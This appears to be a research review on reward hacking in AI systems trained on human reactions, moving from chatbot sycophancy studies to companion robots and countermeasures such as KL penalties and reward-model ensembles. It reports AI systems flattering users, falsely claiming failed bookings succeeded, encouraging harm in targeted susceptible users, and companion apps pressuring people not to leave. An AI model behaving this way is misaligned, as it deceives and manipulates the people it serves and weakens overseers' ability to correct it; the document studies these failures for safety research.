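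Later experiments support OpenAI's claim that people can prefer agreeable answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested 11 chat models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Reddit users had voted that each poster was in the wrong, but on average the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

In one experiment, 804 people read about such a conflict and then saw an AI answer that either supported the person in the wrong or agreed with the human verdict. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. In both, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality.

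| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Written conflicts | People's own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

The written conflicts are clearer evidence that people approved of bad advice, because they came with an independent verdict on who was wrong. In people's own conflicts, some participants may have been right. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised.

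Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary chatbot with three versions of the same model, which were instructed to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the chatbots and rated it from 1 to 5.

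The accurate version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary chatbot and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. Yet people rated their satisfaction with it at 3.76 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary chatbot, and also rated it lower for respect and trust. In another experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the chatbots, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between chatbots.

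This doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The accurate version may have sounded colder, so they could not separate people's reaction to disagreement from their reaction to its tone. A developer who trained on these ratings would also be unable to tell whether a user who gave a low rating disliked the correction or its wording.

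Users don't always prefer more flattery, however. In Naveed and Fain's study, participants rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary chatbot, which already agreed with users often. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that participants, if anything, liked a more sycophantic chatbot less than the standard one. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, though not because it was more sycophantic. The paper suggests companies may already have adjusted their models to the amount of flattery users like best.

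Training on ratings may not produce extreme flattery, but the amount users rate highest can still be too much. If people give the highest ratings to a chatbot that sometimes drops a correct answer under pressure, more ratings will not train it to keep that answer.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulated purchase showed whether the product met the customer's needs. A larger language model played the customers during training. In one example, an assistant trained on immediate feedback said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

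Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the two assistants. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about hidden features. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5 straight after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and they could keep or return it. Everyone then gave a second rating. The utility score was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, with the maximum for the lowest price.

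| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating | Later rating | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company looking only at those ratings would have had no reason to avoid the worse assistant. That assistant's ratings also had no significant correlation with how good people's purchases were. The experiment covered a simple purchase with one clear requirement. With a comforting conversation, it would be harder to say when the outcome is known or what would count as regret.

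In real conversations, users may never discover that the advice was bad. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Another Claude model flagged conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, including when a user appeared to have adopted a false belief.

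Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's guidance in ways that seemed to go against their own values. This is partly because the researchers found these cases by looking for signs that included expressions of regret. The higher ratings for the other conversations are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and a conversation flagged as risky may have done no harm.

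The same paper tested whether a reward model used for training had learned this bias. It used a standard Anthropic reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts written to invite such answers. This barely changed the share of problematic answers. The reward model was therefore less biased than the raw ratings suggested, but it would not have corrected the problem.

Other effects take weeks to appear. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to build a personal relationship. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging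 on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Ratings from the first day alone would have overstated the lasting appeal of this behaviour almost threefold.

Kirk and colleagues found no overall difference in how helpful people thought the two kinds of chatbot were, and no detectable benefit to psychological or social health from four weeks of use. But people were sadder at the end of conversations with the relationship-seeking versions. They found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most appealing, further evidence that people's approval peaks before the most extreme behaviour.

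Repeated use does not always lower the ratings. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to talk with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to use no chatbot. People found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and understanding throughout, and felt increasingly understood by it. But its users were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), though they did not spend less time with others. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

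In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one to continue talking to. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that people don't want a more sycophantic chatbot, because Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with chatbots that deliberately stayed neutral or argued back, not with an ordinary chatbot that already agrees with people often. Their participants were also discussing personal problems, where feeling understood may matter more than in other tasks.

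A reward based on later ratings would have reflected the unsuitable purchases and some of the fading appeal, but not the lower satisfaction with social life, because people still liked the chatbot. Researchers had to ask about something other than the chatbot to detect that effect.

### What carries over to robots

Chat users have time to think before they rate a reply. A user can enjoy a compliment, decide that it is empty and give it a thumbs-down. By contrast, a nervous laugh at a robot may come before the person has formed any opinion. Ratings give people more chance to correct a first impression, yet many users still approved of advice that served them badly. Using involuntary reactions instead would not remove that problem, because someone who likes being flattered may smile sincerely.

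The few users who leave a heart on a message may differ from those who don't. A robot with a camera can reduce this bias by also collecting reactions from people who wouldn't volunteer feedback. But a smile may have nothing to do with the robot, whereas a heart is attached to a particular message.

The pattern behind Meta's farewells could easily appear in a robot. People often smile when they say goodbye, so a robot that scores each moment separately might learn to end visits early. A robot that adds up smiles over time, however, has an incentive to prolong them.

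A robot might also need fewer interactions than a chat system to find such a weakness. Meta needed about a million prompts per version to detect a 9.7% increase in hearts, because only one message in a thousand received one. If people smiled after one in five of a robot's actions, and each reaction were independent, about 4,000 actions per version would be enough to detect the same percentage increase in smiles. Reactions from one household are not independent, so the robot would need more actions than that, but at several hundred a day it could still collect enough within weeks.

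## Earning reactions by influencing the person

A robot that collects thousands of reactions in a few weeks can learn both which actions serve a person and which ones change them. Someone may smile more because the robot has become more useful, or because it has made them lonelier and more attached to it. The reward rises in both cases, so training reinforces whatever the robot did.

### Four routes to a higher reward

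A reaction-based reward reaches the system through a chain of causes:

what the person wants → how they feel → what they show → what the recogniser reads → reward

A useful action gives the person something they already want, so they feel better and the improvement passes down the chain. But an action can also affect any of the first four items in other ways, each of which can raise the reward.

| Route | What the action changes | Example |
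|---|---|---|
| Fooling the recogniser | The reading | The robot stands where the light makes a neutral face look happy |
| Provoking the expression | What the person shows | The robot keeps surprising people or drawing nervous laughter |
| Shifting mood or dependence | How the person feels | The robot discourages visits from friends, so its own company matters more |
| Changing preferences | What the person wants | The robot talks someone out of wanting anything it does badly |

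Training strengthens actions that raise the reward, regardless of what they change. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, therefore argue that maximising a signal creates an incentive to influence its source by any available means. By contrast, a robot rewarded for the number of clean plates in a cupboard gets no extra reward for changing its owner's mood.

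Kingsford noted that recommendation systems rewarded for clicks can cause addiction and echo chambers, and hoped that a measure of satisfaction might avoid these problems. But a system rewarded for smiles could also earn them by changing the person, just as one rewarded for clicks can.

Influence through moods and preferences is the hardest to detect, because the resulting smile is sincere and the recogniser classifies it correctly. A designer can't simply forbid all influence, because it isn't always harmful. For example, a tutor that gets a child to enjoy reading has changed what the child wants.

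### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on recognising happiness

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a reward of this kind for machines far more intelligent than people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it.

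Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug, would satisfy such a machine, and so would quintillions of microscopic mannequins. The machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people.

Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that an intelligent machine would predict the long-term effects of its behaviour. It would learn that people are happy when they have friends, freedom, exercise and a loving family, and unhappy when they are lonely, ill or addicted to drugs. Hibbard wrote that the happiness in his wife's voice motivated him but that he had never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

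Three years later, Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's machine might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) answered that by the time anyone could build such a machine, recognisers would be more accurate than people and such pictures would not fool them. He called the scenario contradictory in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

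Yudkowsky responded in the essay *Magical Categories* (2008) with the example of a machine that learns from pictures of smiles, frowns, cats, boats and cars. One rule that fits all the pictures counts a tiny smiley face as a smile and another does not, so the pictures can't determine which rule the machine learns. Yudkowsky added that even a machine with a perfect concept of a smile could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then make copies.

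Hibbard was right that a capable machine could tell a picture from a person, but it could still earn reward for making pictures that the recogniser mistakes for people. The reward depends on the recogniser, which in the 2001 proposal is a fixed part learned by simpler machines.

Hibbard assumed in 2006 that engineers would keep improving the recogniser. That would answer the objections that smiley faces and mannequins could earn reward, as long as recognition improved faster than the policy found new errors. A good recogniser of happiness, which Hibbard had proposed, could also answer the objection about permanently wired smiles by rejecting forced ones, whereas a robot rewarded for smiles alone would still earn reward by forcing them.

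The objection about the drug remains, because someone who has taken it may feel happy, and then the recogniser is correct to report happiness. Looking further ahead helps if the drug eventually makes people miserable, but not if it keeps them cheerful for life. Hibbard's example of his wife doesn't answer the objection, since he presumably cared about more than the sound of her voice. His machine would also need a goal beyond producing signs of happiness, and learning what usually causes those signs doesn't give it one.

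Hibbard had already revised the proposal in 2004 so that the machine would keep updating what it counted as happiness, based on whether people agreed. People could then reject drugged smiles as a sign of happiness. But agreement is another human reaction, and the machine could influence that too. Yudkowsky objected that it might manufacture things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" More simply, a companion robot could persuade its owner to agree.

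### Social reward hacking

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) names a version of the problem that doesn't require superintelligence, *social reward hacking*. An AI system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions, gaining short-term reward at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. The reward might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings.

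Chatbots can earn reactions by influencing the person, for example through excessive flattery or by discouraging people from deleting a companion app. Attachment can also make people reluctant to delete an app, even if the chatbot doesn't ask them to stay. Users of companion apps have reported distress when a service was temporarily unavailable and grief when one closed. Such attachment makes it harder to change or shut down a system that is doing harm.

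The term "social reward hacking" covers only some of the ways a system can earn reactions by influencing people. A robot that drops trays to make people laugh may be hacking its reward, but it isn't using a social cue. The term also doesn't imply a plan to manipulate. Kirk and colleagues suggest that social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can at least recognise and guard against a deliberate manipulator, such as a scammer.

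In an older thought experiment, a cleaning robot knocks over vases to earn reward for cleaning up. A companion robot could similarly upset people to earn reward for cheering them up. One reward that Jaques and colleagues gave their early chatbots favoured conversations in which the user's happiest message came after the unhappiest. A system can earn such a reward by comforting someone who is sad, or by upsetting someone who was fine and then comforting them.

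Suppose a robot's reward is the rise from a person's lowest mood to their highest mood afterwards. Cheering them up from 0 to 0.5 earns 0.5. Insulting them until their mood falls to −0.4, then apologising until it reaches 0.3, earns 0.7, even though it leaves them less happy than cheering them up would.

### When the system can change what someone wants

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the reward function stays the same whatever the system does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its model adds the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, and the same action can earn different rewards under different values of θ.

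If people always judge the system as they are at that moment, the total over H steps is

U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁) + … + R_θₕ₋₁(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁), with h = H

Here s is the outside situation, a is the action, and R_θ is the reward given by a person in cognitive state θ. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. A smile-based reward has the same form, because a smile depends on the person's current state, including any changes the system has already caused.

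In their main example, a recommendation system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob hates them, so the first one earns −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns 100. If leaving him alone earns 0, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns

−100 + 100(H − 1)

That is −100 for one step, 0 for two and 800 for ten. With three or more steps, the system gets more reward by changing Bob than by respecting his original wishes. If the series continues forever with a discount factor γ, changing him earns more reward whenever γ is above 0.5.

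Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the original one after a change. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after changing the person than the best it could earn without changing them, changing them is optimal over a long enough period. A large initial penalty only makes the required period longer.

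A system that plans only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, because it would count only the loss of 100. But it could still show people clickbait, which gets their attention now and destroys their trust later. A system that plans further ahead can account for the lost trust, but it can also gain reward by influencing people slowly, so no single planning horizon removes both problems.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose judgement the system should satisfy:

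| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system may make people easier to please |
| The person at the end | The system can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | The system may block later changes of mind |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them improve on that, and may still influence them |
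| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | The system ignores delayed harm |
| One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose that version |
| Every possible version, none of which may do worse than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

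They suggest that standard chat training resembles judging by the person at the end, since people rate an answer after it has affected them.

We can't tell from the rewards alone whether the influence is wrong. Bob's rewards could equally describe someone who hates their first visit to a gym and loves every later one. Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story about identical numbers can make the influence seem desirable. A designer therefore can't rely on counting smiles and has to decide which changes in a person are acceptable.

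### Training on simulated users

In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested whether a chat model would learn to manipulate people to get good ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and their feedback. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chat model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

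They chose situations in which a bad answer could please the user. Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful behaviour in all four:

- When users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or commit violence, it gave it.
- When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, it left out the bad consequences.
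- When users expressed political opinions, it agreed strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

In these tests, every simulated user rewarded such answers. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy-style conversations with a mix of users, only 2% of whom would reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to identify those users from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

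Even if only a few users are susceptible, a model can learn to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else careful advice. Suppose that 98% of users give careful advice a score of 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while the other 2% give careful advice 0.3 and harmful encouragement 0.9.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.116 |
| Advise everyone carefully | 0.790 |
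| Encourage only the susceptible 2% | 0.802 |

Targeting the 2% adds only 0.012 to the reward, but training still favours it because it doesn't reduce the reward from other users. Targeting also makes the harm easy to miss. On standard tests of flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. A home robot has even less need to distinguish between users, because it can learn the weaknesses of the few people in its home.

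When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, but a developer who relied on it could easily mistake manipulation for concern for the user.

The experiment's main weakness is that it used simulated users instead of real people. Williams and colleagues instructed these users to reward certain bad answers, and they acknowledge that some of the reactions were unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find and exploit susceptible users if they exist, but not how many there are. Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, though all of these models are small by current standards.

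Evidence from real people is milder. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead evaluators about factual and programming questions. The flattering GPT-4o update and users' ratings of Claude conversations suggest that real feedback can contain the same incentive. However, Anthropic's test of a standard reward model suggests that not every training method amplifies it.

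### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Meta's assistant, trained on heart reactions, said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Several companion apps do the opposite and try to keep people who are. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o hold 200 short conversations with each of six popular apps and end each conversation by saying goodbye.

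Across five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and others implied that the chatbot would suffer without them. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced no such replies.

To measure the effect on real people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or keep talking.

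| Reply to the farewell | Further messages, average | Further seconds, average |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretending to grab the person's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complaining that they hadn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that they were leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pleading that it needed them | 0.93 | 42 |

The researchers statistically linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, and found no significant role for enjoyment or guilt. They also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In 75% of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely.

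All this would increase a reward based on messages or minutes. A reward based on facial emotion might penalise the replies that made people angry, but it would probably not penalise the hint, which worked by arousing curiosity. In a further experiment, the manipulative replies made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, especially when the language was coercive or needy. A reward for long-term use might therefore discourage coercive or needy replies but not subtler manipulation.

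The audit doesn't show how the apps came to behave this way. Training for longer conversations could have produced the replies, but so could a company's written instructions or the personality of a user-created character. The experiment shows that such replies would score well under an engagement reward, but it doesn't show that any of these apps learned them from one.

### How far chat systems can move people

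The damage a system can do by changing what people want depends on how easily their wants change. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, the models moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and canvassers by about 7 pence.

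People also rated the AI as more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. They were poor at noticing when a persuader made false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A system trained on such ratings would get almost no signal to stop making false claims.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new decision about donating. These effects came from single conversations, though, whereas a companion robot could influence someone every day.

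Daily contact with a chatbot doesn't necessarily change a person's views much. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users into an argument.

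Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the large effects seen in studies have not appeared outside them. The two kinds of result are compatible, because AI can be very persuasive when someone has a conversation designed to persuade them but have little effect when the subject rarely comes up.

Neither result directly measures what a reaction-trained system would do. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A companion robot may also gain no reward from changing anyone's politics. Training would favour whatever changes raised its reward most easily, such as a habit of turning to the robot when bored. Weak political influence over eight weeks is little evidence of how easily such habits form.

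A system that can sense people's bodily reactions might influence them more. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested a chatbot that could adapt to physiological signals. People's opinions moved towards the chatbot's in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and in 12 of 46 without it. The sample is small, and the study measured opinions immediately after the conversations, so the difference may not last. But a robot that learns from faces and voices would already have similar information.

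### Evidence from physical robots

None of these studies shows a physical robot learning to upset, deceive or manipulate people for reward. The experiments on manipulation and persuasion all used chat systems, and Kingsford's robot that startles people is hypothetical. Weber and colleagues' joke robot and Qureshi and colleagues' Pepper did learn from people, but neither learned to do any of these things.

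They were also unlikely to produce it, because the joke robot and Pepper each had only a few actions. Neither could discourage a visit from a friend or hint at a secret when someone tried to leave. A home robot that speaks through a language model could do both, and would have months to learn whether they worked.

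## Countermeasures and how well they work

Designers can intervene at any of the five links between a person's feeling and a robot's behaviour. Software that considers context can interpret smiles better, and stochastic TAMER is designed to correct for undeserved praise. In most studies, though, researchers accept that the reward will contain errors and try to stop the policy from exploiting them. Nearly all of this work used language models or simple simulations, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to a companion robot.

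### Keeping the policy close to a trusted one

The usual safeguard for chat systems is a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy. The reference is often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard objective:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the user's message, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference policy. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Training usually applies this penalty to each word. If the new policy makes a word ten times as likely as the reference policy did, the penalty for using that word is β × log 10, or about 2.3β.

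The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the reference policy's probability of each action by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The invented robot, for example, can help quietly (smile score 0.1, satisfaction 0.7), tell jokes (0.5, 0.8) or startle people (0.6, 0.1). Its reference policy chooses these actions 70%, 29% and 1% of the time.

| β | Chance of startling | Average smile score | Average satisfaction |
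|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 0.02 | 84% | 0.58 | 0.21 |

A strong enough penalty leaves the person slightly better off, because the robot jokes more and still rarely startles anyone. With a weak penalty, the robot mostly startles people. The smile score rises with each row of the table, so the designer can't use it to choose β.

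Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation experiment with open models. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters. In those runs, a KL penalty alone prevented over-optimisation only at a weight of 0.2, which also made the system perform considerably worse. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained chat models on scores from other language models and left out the KL penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance.

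A KL penalty works best against bizarre behaviour. It kept Jaques and colleagues' early chatbots from producing garbled questions, although people rated the results no higher than the original chatbots. It is much weaker against a hack that looks normal. Han and colleagues used KL penalties in the heart-emoji experiment, but Meta's assistant still learned to say goodbye too often. The original model already produced friendly farewells, so making them four times as likely adds a penalty of only about 1.4β.

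*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a bad proxy but doesn't fix the proxy. Some developers have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as mathematics, partly because it slows training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) warns that dropping it is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model.

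*Gradient regularisation*, an alternative to a KL penalty, is based on the idea that many reward errors are narrow peaks, where a small change in the answer causes a large jump in score. It penalises the policy according to how steeply its expected reward changes with its parameters. This steers training towards broad plateaus, where the reward is more likely to be accurate. The method did better than a KL penalty in several experiments, and it stopped a small model from exploiting the judge that marked its mathematics answers.

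Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule out a plateau where the reward is wrong. A robot rewarded when people smile back at it might find one, since many slightly different robot smiles would all earn the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead limits how far the policy's answers drift as a group, which is meant to leave the policy more freedom than a penalty on each word.

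### Stopping early and giving reactions less weight

Since true reward often rises before it falls, a designer can also stop training near the peak. The peak is hard to find because the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall. Early stopping therefore requires a separate measure of how well the system serves people. It also works better for a chat model that a company trains once than for a robot that keeps learning in someone's home.

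Another option is to give reactions a low weight beside other rewards. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was an effective practical way to limit over-optimisation, and they saw repetitive goodbyes only at the highest weight. But a weighted sum always allows some trade between reactions and helpfulness. Suppose the reward is

0.7 × helpfulness + w × heart score

A plain answer has a helpfulness of 0.8 and a heart score of 0.2. Adding a needless goodbye lowers its helpfulness to 0.7 and raises its heart score to 0.9. If w is the weight on the heart score, the goodbye changes the reward by −0.1 + 0.7w, which is a gain whenever w is above about 0.14. If the goodbye lowered helpfulness by only 0.01, it would raise the reward at any weight above about 0.014. A low weight therefore rules out only the hacks that noticeably reduce helpfulness.

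The designer could instead use a *constraint*, such as requiring a helpfulness of at least 0.75, and let the system maximise hearts only among answers that meet it. The answer with a helpfulness of 0.7 would then be ruled out, however many hearts it attracted. Han and colleagues suggest such a constraint for the goodbye problem but leave it to future work. They expect a helpfulness model to accept a farewell when the user is leaving and reject it otherwise. The general method is not new, as they cite earlier systems that trained on several rewards under constraints.

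In Meta's training, Han and colleagues paired each reward model with its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score the answers that the system was learning to make more lovable. The suggested constraint would have both models score the same answer, which makes it more promising. It would still depend on the helpfulness model being right, and the system would gain nothing from being more helpful than the threshold requires. A goodbye that lowered the helpfulness score by only 0.01 would also pass.

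### Asking several reward models

A designer who doubts a reward model can train several and combine their scores, which is called an *ensemble*. If the models make different mistakes, a policy that fools one will probably not fool the rest. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining them: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last of these is

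average score − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose three models score a loud bang at 0.90, 0.20 and 0.10, and a joke at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The bang has the higher average, 0.40 against 0.35, but both cautious rules choose the joke. The joke's lowest score is 0.30, against 0.10 for the bang. With λ at 0.5, the disagreement penalty lowers the bang's average to about 0.34 and leaves the joke's at almost 0.35.

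Coste and colleagues replaced a single reward model with five small ones and compared two cautious rules for combining their scores with a plain average. When the system chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Final performance improved by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of the weight needed when the penalty was used alone, and it barely reduced performance.

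These results are encouraging, but the experiments used a larger reward model in place of human raters. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained ensembles on real human preferences and found smaller benefits. Some ensembles combined models that shared their *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and others combined models pretrained separately. On a summarising task, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the starting system 85.3% of the time for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles pretrained separately.

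Even the more varied ensembles had faults in common. In one set of training data, about 8% of answers were lists, both among those people preferred and among those they rejected. After training on an ensemble's score, about half of the system's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and in another, where the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models gave higher scores for these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the models in an ensemble tend to disagree about close decisions but disagree too little about behaviour far from their training data, where optimisation takes the system.

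Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error limits an ensemble. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the error of their average score has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging four judges' scores cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single judge's if their errors are uncorrelated. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges reduced the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.56 between their errors. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the variance below 56% of a single judge's.

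If all the judges in an ensemble share an error, nobody can detect it from their scores alone. Suppose every judge overrates startling jokes by 0.5. Their scores would be the same if startling jokes really were 0.5 better. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two cases.

In another test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems, but choosing the answer with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct one for only 10%, which was 2.8 percentage points more than with single judges. No more sophisticated way of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average at picking correct answers. The ensemble greatly reduced how much the winning answer's score overstated its quality, so it was more useful for avoiding false confidence than for finding good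 answers.

The computing power that ensembles require is becoming less of an obstacle. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less of it because their members share most of one network, or because the developer averages their parameters into a single model. These methods may reduce the variety that makes an ensemble useful.

In an ensemble of models that recognise human reactions, the choice of members matters more than their number. Several smile detectors trained on similar web photographs would probably share many errors. Even perfect detectors would all classify a nervous laugh as laughter. An ensemble can therefore reduce errors in recognising an expression, but it doesn't correct mistakes about what the expression means.

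### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method, *inverse reward design*, questions the reward function itself. The robot treats the function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, and remembers the setting for which the designer wrote it. The method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that produce good behaviour in the settings they have in mind:

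probability of writing a reward function ∝ exp(c × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

The number c reflects how competent the robot assumes the designer to be. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which objectives the designer might have intended, given the reward function they wrote.

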